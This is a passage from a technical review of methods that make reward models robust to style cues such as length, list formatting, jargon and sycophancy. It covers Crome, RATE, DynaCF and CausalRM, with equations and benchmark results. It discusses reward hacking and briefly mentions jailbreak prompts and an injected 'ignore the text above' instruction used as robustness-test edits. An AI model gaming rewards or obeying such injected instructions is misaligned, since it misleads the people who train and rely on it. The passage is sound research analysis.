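L = Σ −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) + λ Σ ½ [ −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) ]

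where Δ = r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂)

The sum on the left is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss over the original, upgraded and degraded pairs, with y_w as the winner and y_l as the loser. The sum on the right covers the tied pairs, with x′ as the unrelated question. Each of its terms averages the loss for y₁ winning and the loss for y₂ winning. This average is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. The paper's equation has a minus sign before the tie sum, which would push tied scores apart, but the text shows this is a slip.

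A model that ignores the question can't minimize both sums. If it scores an original answer above its degraded version by d, it gives the same gap under the unrelated question, where the target is a tie. For one comparison of each type, its lowest possible total loss is about 1.12, at d = log 3. A model that uses the question can get close to 0.69, but to do so it only has to notice whether the answer matches the question's topic. That is much easier than telling "$2 off the total" from "$2 off each pen", as crossed pairs require.

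### What the ties leave open

A tie trains only the difference between two scores. Suppose a question about the length of a rope comes with two solutions to the pens problem, one with 12 × 5 = 60 and the other with 12 × 5 = 62. The loss is 0.69 whether both score −5 or both score 5, so the tie doesn't teach the model that both are bad answers to the rope question.

RRM teaches relevance by ranking an answer to the question above one borrowed from another question. Crome has no such comparisons, so its model can learn relevance only from the original pairs and from questions where Gemini lists relevance as an attribute. The model may still learn some of it. On the Focus subset of *RewardBench 2*, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly different prompt, Crome scored 73.9, compared with 58.6 for standard training and 75.2 for RRM.

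In the rope example, the equation 12 × 5 = 62 is false whatever the question, so a model that penalized bad arithmetic would score the correct version higher and incur a greater loss. The tie makes sense if the score measures whether a text solves the rope problem, since neither does. But it discourages the model from penalizing errors independently of the question.

### A theorem and its awkward assumption

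The first version of the Crome paper, from June 2025, has a theorem about the upgraded and degraded pairs. In an idealized setting, Srivastava and colleagues show that training on these pairs recovers the true weights of the quality attributes, with an error that hardly depends on how many surface attributes there are. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every attribute is either +1 or −1.
- The true reward is a sum of a few terms, each containing one quality attribute or the product of two.
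- The learned reward has the same form but may also include surface attributes.
- Each rewrite flips exactly one quality attribute and holds the others fixed.
- Surface attributes are not effects of quality attributes, so flipping a quality attribute leaves them unchanged.

The learner also sees exact differences in reward, not just which answer won, and picks the weights with the smallest total size that fit them. For k quality attributes, ℓ surface attributes and m pairs, the error is at most a constant times

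T · ( 4/k + √( 8 log(k + ℓ) / m ) )

where T is the total size of the true weights left over after setting aside the largest ones. With five quality attributes, going from 100 surface attributes to 10,000 increases the square root by only about 40 per cent.

A small example shows why the last assumption in the list matters. Let the learned reward be αC + βS, where C is accuracy and S is length, and let the true weights be α = 2 and β = 0. Flipping accuracy from +1 to −1 lowers the true reward by 4. If length stays the same, the pair gives the equation 2α = 4, so α must be 2, and minimizing the total size of the weights sets β to 0. But if the less accurate version is also shorter, S flips too and the equation becomes 2α + 2β = 4. The true weights satisfy this equation, but so do α = 0 and β = 2, which reward only length. The total size of the weights is 2 in both cases, so minimizing it doesn't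 favor the true weights.

Srivastava and colleagues justify the ties as a way to prevent this kind of side effect, which their theorem rules out. In the small example, the ties solve the problem. When the answers are paired with an unrelated question, accuracy no longer counts but the lengths still differ, so a tie gives 2β = 0 and leaves α = 2. However, the theorem covers neither this combination nor the original preference pairs, which stay in the training data and contain the correlations that Crome is supposed to counteract. The version published at ICLR 2026 omits the theorem except for a remark about its error bound.

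### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench measures how often a model prefers the better of two answers. Srivastava and colleagues tested two designs built on Gemma-2-9B. A pairwise model reads the question and both answers together and predicts which answer is better, without scoring each one. A Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately. "Chat-Hard" is the benchmark's set of difficult chat questions, and the average also includes an easier chat set on which all the models scored 96 to 98.

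| Design | Training | Average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Standard | 81.22 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.54 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.84 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |
| Bradley-Terry | Standard | 79.14 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| Bradley-Terry | RRM | 83.46 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Bradley-Terry | Crome | 85.46 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

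Each figure is the mean of three training runs, and the averages varied little between runs. More data doesn't explain Crome's lead, since RRM did no better when trained on 50 per cent more data.

Crome's 7-point lead over RRM in reasoning applies only to the pairwise design, where the standard model was weak. With Bradley-Terry, which is what "reward model" usually means, the lead is 1.35 points. Most of the improvement is in safety, where a model should prefer refusals of harmful requests. Without the safety set, the Bradley-Terry version of Crome would be about a point behind RRM on average.

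The safety gain was also smaller when the reward models were used to select answers. When the pairwise models chose among 32 answers to harmful requests, the chosen answer complied with the request in 39.4 per cent of cases with Crome, 41.7 per cent with RRM and 42.1 per cent with standard training. All three rates were higher with 32 answers to choose from than with 2.

On Chat-Hard, Crome scored 3.3 points lower than RRM in the Bradley-Terry design, and it also scored lower in both designs built on Qwen2.5-7B. Many of the wrong answers in that set are good replies to a slightly different request, so RRM's training on borrowed answers probably helps.

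Crome's lead over RRM shrank to an average of 1.8 points when training started from better data, 20,000 questions from the Skywork preference dataset. Crome doesn't seem to merely copy the language model that writes its data. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 84.96 when it judged the RewardBench pairs directly, about 3 points below the pairwise model trained on its rewrites. But that model had also learned from the original preference pairs, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

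### Edits that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests invariance by applying 28 edits to RewardBench. Some follow templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases, or target code, math or safety. The edits should not change which answer is better, so a robust model should still prefer the same one.

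The benchmark was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with advice from its creators and reported results for 23 edits. The table shows Crome's lead over RRM in accuracy points for the models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Edit | Pairwise | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 23 | +9.1 | +5.2 |
| Paraphrase | +5.6 | +5.6 |
| Answer formats swapped in math pairs | +24.5 | +17.5 |
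| Jailbreak prompt 2 | +50.1 | −7.1 |
| Jailbreak prompt 4 | +50.7 | +17.5 |
| The comment "# bad" added to every line of both programs | +0.6 | −18.9 |
| The other answer's code added after each program | −31.1 | +0.6 |
| Number of edits where Crome did better | 21 | 15 |

The pairwise average depends heavily on the jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to answer a harmful request. Three of the four jailbreak prompts contribute 5.6 of the 9.1 points. The median lead is also 5.6 points, so the improvement is fairly broad but smaller than the average suggests. The Bradley-Terry results are more mixed.

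The 31-point loss has more to do with reasoning than style. After that edit, both answers contain the same two programs in opposite orders. Only the first program runs, because it ends by returning a result. To rank the answers correctly, a model has to work out which code runs, and the pairwise Crome model was much worse at this than RRM. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, Crome was almost 20 points better on the same edit, so the failure may be specific to one base model.

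Another test used only RewardBench pairs in which the right answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome was right on 83.2 per cent of them, RRM on 67.7 per cent and the standard model on 63.5 per cent. This suggests that Crome relies less on length, but refusals tend to be short, so part of the difference probably comes from the safety gain.

### Which comparisons produce the gains

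Srivastava and colleagues also trained pairwise models without ties and with other kinds of tie. The figures are again leads over RRM.

| New comparisons | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded and degraded pairs only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| With ties under an unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| With ties between an answer and its paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
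| With ties between the preferred answer and a rejected one rewritten to match its content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +4.5 | +12.5 |

The paper's results don't support its claim that every kind of tie improves on the upgraded and degraded pairs alone. The ties under an unrelated question, which the final method uses, lowered the reWordBench result by about a point, even though they are meant to teach invariance. They helped almost entirely on Chat-Hard. Liu and colleagues likewise found that removing the ties from RRM made little difference to the language models trained with it.

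Training on pairs labeled as ties under an unrelated question added 0.2 points on reasoning. Nearly all of the reasoning gain therefore comes from the upgraded and degraded pairs, which train the reward model to respond to content.

The quality of the rewrites matters too. When the open model Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, the RewardBench average fell from 87.84 to 85.15, the reasoning score from 94.39 to 91.13 and the reWordBench score from 73.07 to 67.90. All three scores were still higher than RRM's, and Crome did better than RRM on 18 of the 23 edits. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that Crome's strength comes from its causal method. But its lead over RRM on RewardBench halved, so a good part of that lead depends on having a strong model write the pairs.

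### How much the reasoning score reveals about validity

RewardBench's reasoning score combines math and code. Wu and colleagues noticed that in every math pair, the correct solution has its final answer in a box, while the wrong one has it under the heading "# Answer". In one example, a triangle is inscribed in a circle with side AB as the diameter, and angle A is 14°. The correct solution puts the 90° angle at C and gets 76° for angle B, while the wrong one puts the 90° angle at B. A model could pick the correct solution by checking the geometry or by looking for the box.

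If a reward model scored answers only by whether they had the box, its accuracy on the math pairs would fall from 100 per cent to zero when the formats were swapped. One leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent after the swap, so it relied partly on the format.

Crome's large lead over RRM on swapped pairs shows that it depends less on this clue. The lead doesn't prove that Crome judges the mathematics better, because removing a bonus for boxes would by itself raise accuracy on swapped pairs. Removing the bonus alone should not raise accuracy on the original pairs, where the box points to the right solution. Crome's reasoning score on the original pairs did rise, which suggests that Crome also became more sensitive to content. But that score includes code, so the rise could come from there.

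Even without the box, these pairs test validity only loosely. The right solution is a human-written reference and the wrong one comes from a language model, so the writing style could reveal which is right. A model could also work out the final answer and ignore the steps.

Other math results are less encouraging. On the math subset of *RewardBench 2*, Crome scored 61.75, below both standard training at 63.93 and RRM at 66.12. The subset has only 183 problems, so Crome's deficit to RRM is eight problems and may be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Crome was consistently ahead of the other two in best-of-N on GSM8K with up to 16 solutions, but that task doesn't require finding the error in a wrong solution. All the GSM8K results were between about 85 and 89 per cent.

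A more direct test would compare valid solutions with copies that contain one wrong step but otherwise keep the same wording and format. Srivastava and colleagues report no such test.

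## Training on answers with altered presentation

Crome edits an answer's content and tries to preserve its style. Other methods instead change the answer's length, layout or tone, keep the content, and train the reward model to react less to the change. This reduces the influence of style, sometimes by a lot. It has helped much less with scoring mathematics, and one of the trained models performed close to chance.

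### Measuring the effect of style by rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much one attribute of an answer, such as its length, changes a reward model's score. Rewriting an answer to a different length can also correct its spelling or tidy its lists, and those changes can affect the score too. RATE therefore rewrites the answer a second time, back towards its original length, and compares the scores of the two rewrites.

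Let W be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of answer y with W set to w. For an answer that starts out long, the effect of length is

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

and for one that starts out short it is

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The estimate is the average difference over all the answers. The rewriting model produces both texts in each comparison, so if it always corrects typos, neither text has any.

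Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos to film reviews, but only to reviews that begin with a vowel. The attribute was whether a review begins with a vowel, which should have no effect on the score. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr":

| Version | Begins with | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a vowel | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | a consonant | no | −5.6 |
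| Second rewrite | a vowel | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct value, 0. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's stayed near zero.

Length is a harder case. The paper lists the reward model ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen forum answers and their rewrites. On average, greater length seems to add 0.019 points when estimated with one rewrite and 0.002 with two, while the original scores range from 0.08 to 0.14. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show where the difference between the two estimates comes from. An answer about solid-state drives originally scored 0.134, then 0.174 after lengthening and 0.163 after shortening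 again. Some of the gain that remained probably comes from tidier formatting, but the shortened version also kept an explanation that the original lacked, that small drives suit compact devices.

RATE gives the correct average effect if the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute. Changing an answer's length can easily break the first condition, because lengthening tends to add facts and shortening tends to remove them. The estimate then includes the value of those facts. If the second rewrite doesn't fully restore the original length, the two rewrites also differ too little in length, and the estimate is too small.

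This matters for RATE's estimates of the effect of length, which for several leading reward models were much smaller than those from a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. Their estimates are also averages, so a model that rewards length in some answers and penalizes it in others could appear unbiased. Among the eight forum answers, the longer rewrite scored higher in five and lower in three.

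### Comparing answers of the same length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) started from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 19 variants per pair. Half change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding filler or cutting repeated sentences. The other half keep roughly the same length but change the content, for example by removing details or replacing a fact.

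Kim and colleagues next look for pairs where a reward model seems to choose by length. When the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, they take a version of A cut to B's length, A′, and score it against B. If B now scores higher, the preference has flipped. They call a pair length-biased when more than half of such comparisons flip, which happened for 47 per cent of the pairs. The training data then include A′ against B, with B labelled as preferred, and original answers against worse versions of the same length, with the original labelled as preferred. The total is about 412,000 training pairs.

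The label that ranks B above A′ is questionable. It comes from a reward model's second comparison, although the original label ranked A above B. If A was better because of its content, and A′ keeps that content, A′ should still rank above B and the new label is wrong. If A′ has lost something important, B may be the better answer, but then the changed ranking doesn't show that the model ranked A higher because of its length.

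Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs. The table shows its accuracy before and after this training, along with the accuracy expected from guessing. The first row uses pairs where people preferred the much shorter answer, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena pairs with a much shorter winner | 24.9% | 49.3% | 50% |
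| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% | 50% |
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 49.1% | 50% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% | 50% |
| *RewardBench 2*, math | 35.0% | 24.4% | 25% |

The first row shows that the model lost its strong preference for long answers, but the other rows suggest that it gained little else. A model that chose at random would also have no length bias, and it would get almost exactly the results in the "After" column. The starting model was weak, but training removed most of the skill it had in chat and mathematics. Its *RewardBench 2* average also fell, from 29.3 to 27.6 per cent. The paper reports a rise because it lists the starting average as 25.0, but the starting model's five subset scores average 29.3.

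Even so, training with the new reward model produced a better language model. It won 37.2 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons against Llama 2 7B, up from 19.0 per cent with the old reward model, and its answers were just over half as long. Either the new reward model kept some useful signal, or the old one's preference for length did so much harm that removing it was enough to improve the language model.

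### Training against five features of style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models for bias towards five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. The researchers use RATE's double rewriting to make two versions of an answer, one with more of the feature. Three people then choose the better version in each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers measure how often a model scores the version with more of the feature higher, which they call skew, and how often its choice differs from the human majority's. Across the five features, the choices of their four reward models differed from the human majority's 39.4 per cent of the time.

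Part of the cause is in the training data. When only one of two answers was a list, annotators chose the list 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time.

To correct a bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues take preference pairs in which neither answer shows the feature. GPT-4o adds the feature to the rejected answer, and the preference label stays the same. In the pens problem, a rejected solution with the answer $56 might gain a paragraph of financial jargon, but the plain $58 solution would still be labeled as preferred. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature was enough to change the reward models noticeably. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

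| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5 per cent, and RewardBench scores stayed about the same. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. A model that learns to mark down the vague answers is responding to content more than to a surface pattern, though, because those answers list many broad claims without explaining any of them.

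The labels probably explain the slight worsening for structure and sycophancy. Suppose the preferred answer leads the rejected one by q points without the feature, and the model gives b points for the feature. The loss on a new pair is −log σ(q − b). It keeps falling as b falls, even below zero, so these pairs train the model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. Crome's tie pairs, by contrast, have their lowest loss when the scores are equal. Before the correction, the models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy was somewhat weaker, so pushing both scores down moved the models away from human judgement.

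The structure test may also be flawed. The prompt for its second rewrite should remove list formatting, but instead it asks to remove language that agrees with the user, exactly as the sycophancy prompt does. This could be a copying mistake in the paper. If the researchers did use that prompt, both versions of many answers would still have been lists.

Wu and colleagues train for invariance more directly, by adding a penalty to the usual loss for any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The model was more robust on *reWordBench* even under edits quite unlike paraphrasing, such as an added instruction to ignore the text above.

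### Three styles of right and wrong answers

Most of this work reports results on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which separates invariance to style from sensitivity to errors better than an average score does. In most pairs, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so that differences in style between models would not reveal which one was right. For chat questions, a prompt full of bad examples led GPT-4o to add factual errors to a correct answer. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled many solutions and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

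GPT-4o then rewrote each detailed, formatted answer twice, once without the formatting and once as a short summary. With three styles for the right answer and three for the wrong one, each question gives nine comparisons. "Easy" is the accuracy when the right answer has the richer style, "Normal" when the styles match, and "Hard" when the wrong answer has the richer style.

In one example, a reward model called URM barely penalized a factual error. It gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

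Suppose a reward model favours the right answer by a margin q when the styles match, and adds a fixed bonus s for the richer style. It is then right on a Normal pair if q > 0, on an Easy pair if q + s > 0, and on a Hard pair if q − s > 0. Removing the bonus raises Hard accuracy and lowers Easy accuracy until both equal Normal accuracy, which doesn't change. A rise in Hard accuracy alone is therefore evidence that the model relies less on style. A rise in Normal accuracy would be evidence that it has become better at telling right from wrong.

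*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections for length consistently raised Hard accuracy and lowered Easy accuracy. Wang and colleagues weighted each training pair based on its estimated effect on the RM-Bench losses. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, while Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and Normal accuracy by 1.5.

### DynaCF: giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

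*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses reworded answers to decide how much each training pair should count. It produces several copies of the preferred answer using fixed rules rather than a language model. The rules remove headings and bullet points, shorten repetitive text, or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. They are stricter for mathematics, where a copy must keep every number and at least 85 per cent of the words and symbols.

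Let m be the margin of the preferred answer y_c over the rejected answer y_r, and let m_k be the margin when the k-th copy replaces y_c. The sensitivity of the pair is

S = average of |m − m_k| + μ · (share of copies with m_k < 0)

The first term measures how far the rewording moves the margin. The second adds a penalty, of size μ, for copies that lose to the rejected answer. The weight of the pair is

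w = max( w_min, 1 − γS )

and its loss is w · [ −log σ(m) ], the Bradley-Terry loss times the weight. In the experiments γ was 1 and w_min was 0.1, so every pair kept at least a tenth of its weight.

Suppose the preferred solution to the pens problem has a heading and a cheerful greeting, and its margin over a wrong solution is 0.5. Without the heading the margin is 0.3, and without the greeting it is −0.1. The shifts are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. One of the two altered copies scores below the wrong solution, so with μ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.25. That gives S = 0.65 and a weight of 0.35. The weight reduces the loss on this pair from 0.47 to 0.17, and the pair has about a third of its previous influence on the model's update.

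The formula uses the absolute size of the shift, so a copy that does better than the original also lowers the weight. If removing the greeting raised the margin from 0.5 to 1.4, the shift would be 0.9 and that copy alone would push the weight to its minimum, even though the preference clearly didn't depend on the greeting. The weight also depends on the scale of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix in advance, so a model whose scores are twice as far apart will seem twice as sensitive.

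Liu and colleagues used both the ordinary loss and DynaCF to train reward models of two sizes on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. The table gives the models' accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Code | Math | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Bradley-Terry | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 65.5 | 62.6 | 67.3 | 80.5 | 69.0 |
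| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 71.2 | 63.4 | 69.2 | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Bradley-Terry | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 71.0 | 91.3 | 74.2 |

Easy accuracy held steady, and Normal accuracy rose by 3.8 points for the smaller model but only 1.4 for the larger, so the method seems to do more than trade Easy accuracy for Hard accuracy. One plausible reason is that training now gives the most weight to pairs where style explains the preference least, so the model has to use content to predict more of the labels. The paper gives no error margins for these results.

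Accuracy also depends on when the weights are computed. When Liu and colleagues computed them once before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy was 66.4 per cent, lower than the 69.0 per cent without weights. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7 per cent. Updating them repeatedly gave between 70.6 and 73.1 per cent, and more frequent updates gave higher accuracy. Before training, the part of the model that outputs the score has learned nothing, so its response to rewording is a poor predictor of which pairs will later lead it to rely on style.

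Fixed weights may still work. Wang and colleagues took fixed weights from a fully trained reward model, and these transferred to smaller and larger models of the same family. DynaCF's comparison doesn't include a version in which a fully trained Bradley-Terry model supplies the weights for a second training run, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from constantly updating the weights and how much comes from measuring sensitivity on a model that has already picked up the bias.

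The copies were more useful for setting weights than as training examples. When Liu and colleagues also trained the model to prefer each copy to the rejected answer, overall accuracy fell from 73.1 to 72.6, and to 71.8 when these pairs were given more weight. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that training on rewritten answers raised average Hard accuracy across five reward models by only 2.0 points, compared with 4.2 for RRM's borrowed answers and 8.3 for their own method, which edits only the model's final scoring layer. They built the two alternatives themselves, so the comparison may favour their method.

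### Less reliance on style, but little change in mathematics

DynaCF raised math accuracy by only 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.2 in the larger, whereas a clear gain would be expected if ignoring style made a reward model check reasoning. Chat and safety account for more than four-fifths of the smaller model's overall gain. Its math figure averages the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, so a rise of 5.7 points on the Hard pairs alone would produce the whole 1.9. The model could have achieved that rise just by rewarding headings less.

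Wang and colleagues break their math results down by difficulty, and there the two properties come apart:

| RM-Bench math pairs | Before | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.7 | 77.3 |
| Normal | 60.6 | 58.4 |
| Hard | 21.4 | 35.2 |

The reweighted model relied much less on style, but it was slightly worse at picking the right solution when the styles matched. The three changes cancel out almost exactly in the average. The process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested are similar. Their scores barely changed in response to rewording, but one model's scores also barely changed in response to an unfounded assumption.

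This is unsurprising given the training data. A copy of the $58 solution without its heading can teach a model that the heading adds no value, but it contains no information about whether 12 × 5 is 60. The model has to learn that from the original preference labels, which are a poor source where people judged partly by appearance. Kim and colleagues' pairs do include answers with worsened content at a matched length, yet their model's math accuracy still fell to chance. Their edits remove details or replace facts, which need not introduce an invalid step.

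DynaCF's small gain may have a simpler explanation. Its strict rules for mathematics allow only light edits, such as dropping a greeting or a heading, so most math pairs probably show little sensitivity and keep nearly their full weight. Training on them then changes very little. Looser rules would test more of the style but might delete a step that the solution needs.

The DynaCF paper does not separately report Normal accuracy in mathematics, which would be the most relevant result. Even this accuracy would be an imperfect measure of validity, because RM-Bench labels its math solutions by their final answers.

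## Causal objectives that need no rewritten answers

Some researchers build a causal assumption into the reward model, or into how they use its scores, instead of rewriting answers. This avoids faulty rewrites, but the results depend on whether the assumption is right. The three methods below reduced reliance on some surface patterns, and two raised accuracy in mathematics by a few points. None of the papers tests its causal graph against the data. The most direct test on edited solutions suggests that the reward model got better at recognizing right answers but not valid reasoning.

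### Making the scores look alike across groups

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalize a reward model when its scores are distributed differently in groups of answers that differ in a surface feature. Developers must choose the feature beforehand and measure it in every answer. For length, the researchers sorted the answers into 10 to 30 bins. The loss is

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) + λ Σ MMD( P_m, P_m′ )

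The sum runs over all pairs of bins m and m′, P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, which the paper defines in squared form:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f of ( E_P[ f(r) ] − E_Q[ f(r) ] )²

Here f ranges over a family of smooth functions. With f(r) = r alone, the penalty would compare only the average scores. The larger family also detects differences in spread and shape.

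The real goal, invariance, is stricter. If T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would be with the surface feature set to z, the score should satisfy r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for every answer and every pair of values. Checking this takes two versions of the same answer, which the method is meant to avoid. Equal distributions are necessary for equal scores under the assumed graph, but they don't guarantee them:

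| | Score of short version | Score of long version |
|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 1 | 3 |
| Solution B | 3 | 1 |

Each column contains one 1 and one 3, so the penalty is zero. Yet changing the length moves both scores by 2 points.

The penalty can also apply to a perfect model. Suppose 70 per cent of the long solutions in the data are valid but only 50 per cent of the short ones. A model that gives 1 to valid solutions and 0 to the rest averages 0.7 on long solutions and 0.5 on short ones, and training it to reduce that gap would make its scores less accurate. Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional penalty, which compares the bins separately among preferred answers and among rejected ones. The perfect model incurs no conditional penalty if the preferred solutions are exactly the valid ones.

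Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the right penalty for a text classifier depends on how the data arose. If the label shapes the text, as when a product's category shapes its reviews, the conditional penalty is right. If people judge an existing text, and a hidden common cause links the surface feature to their judgement, the overall penalty is right. If the link comes from how someone selected the data, the conditional penalty can be right. The wrong penalty can do harm. In one test on product reviews, it made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

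Wang and colleagues tested both penalties on an artificial form of sycophancy. They put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer in 80 per cent of pairs and before the rejected one in the rest, then used the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The figure was 62.6 per cent with the overall penalty and 19.8 per cent with the conditional one. That order makes sense because four-fifths of the answers with the phrase were preferred ones, so even a perfect reward model would have violated the overall condition.

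The measure is lenient, though, since a model that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers would count as a success. The answer the user suggested in these prompts was correct, so the test measures a model's tendency to use the phrase more than its tendency to agree with mistakes.

Another experiment had models classify reviews as positive or negative after training on data where every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 59–79 per cent to 97–99 per cent. On film reviews it also reduced the measured bias, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell from 73.9 to 57.6 per cent. A classifier that close to guessing has little bias of any kind, much like the length-corrected reward model of Kim and colleagues. The overall penalty raised accuracy on the same film reviews to 88.0 per cent.

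Only the test for discrimination changed the feature while keeping the rest of the text fixed. It varied age, race and gender in questions such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect of these attributes fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the overall penalty. These figures describe the trained language models' decisions, not the reward scores. None of the experiments involved mathematics.

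### Splitting the internal representation

Naming every surface pattern in advance is hard. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid it with a method called CausalRM. It takes the reward model's internal representation h of a prompt and answer, and converts it into two vectors. The vector c, with 128 numbers, should hold what determines the reward. The vector n, with 512 numbers, should hold everything else. Only c feeds into the score. The full loss is

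L = L_pref + λ₁ KL_c + λ₂ KL_n + λ₃ L_rec − λ₄ L_adv

and its terms are:

- L_pref = −log σ( g(c_w) − g(c_l) ), the Bradley-Terry loss, where g computes the score, w marks the preferred answer and l the rejected one
- KL_c and KL_n, which measure how far the distribution of each vector is from a standard normal distribution and so limit how much information the vector can carry
- L_rec = ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is an attempt to reconstruct h from both vectors, so that information can't simply disappear
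- L_adv = −log σ( a(n_w) − a(n_l) ), the loss of a second scorer a, the adversary, which tries to predict the preference from n alone

The adversary learns to minimize L_adv, while the part of the model that produces n learns to maximize it. Training therefore removes any information in n that helps predict the preference.

But surface patterns predict preferences too. If longer answers usually win, length helps the adversary, so training pushes it out of n. Length also lowers L_pref, so training favors keeping it in c, which is the opposite of the method's purpose. The limit on c may remove features that predict preferences only weakly, but it would do the same to a weak sign of valid reasoning.

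Yang and colleagues prove that the true reward-relevant factors can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation. Their proof assumes that the data comes from several environments in which the surface patterns vary, and that the learned c has the same distribution in all of them. The training loss doesn't use environments, so it doesn't enforce the second assumption.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a measured stand-in for the surface feature, such as length, could help identify surface patterns. Another option is to use labels from several people who all respond to quality but don't all share any one surface preference. If every labeller favours long answers, we can't tell from their labels that length is a surface pattern.

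Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect math solutions. In the table, "Pairs" is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the correct solution higher, and "After RL" is the final-answer accuracy of a language model trained with those scores. GoalRM is an earlier method that adds a contrastive loss to help separate good answers from bad ones.

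| Reward model | Pairs: GSM8K | Pairs: MATH | Pairs: five other sets | After RL: GSM8K | After RL: MATH | After RL: five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.5 | 60.2 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 80.3 | 56.2 | 82.2 | 89.4 | 55.6 | 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 81.7 | 58.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 56.1 | 89.6 |

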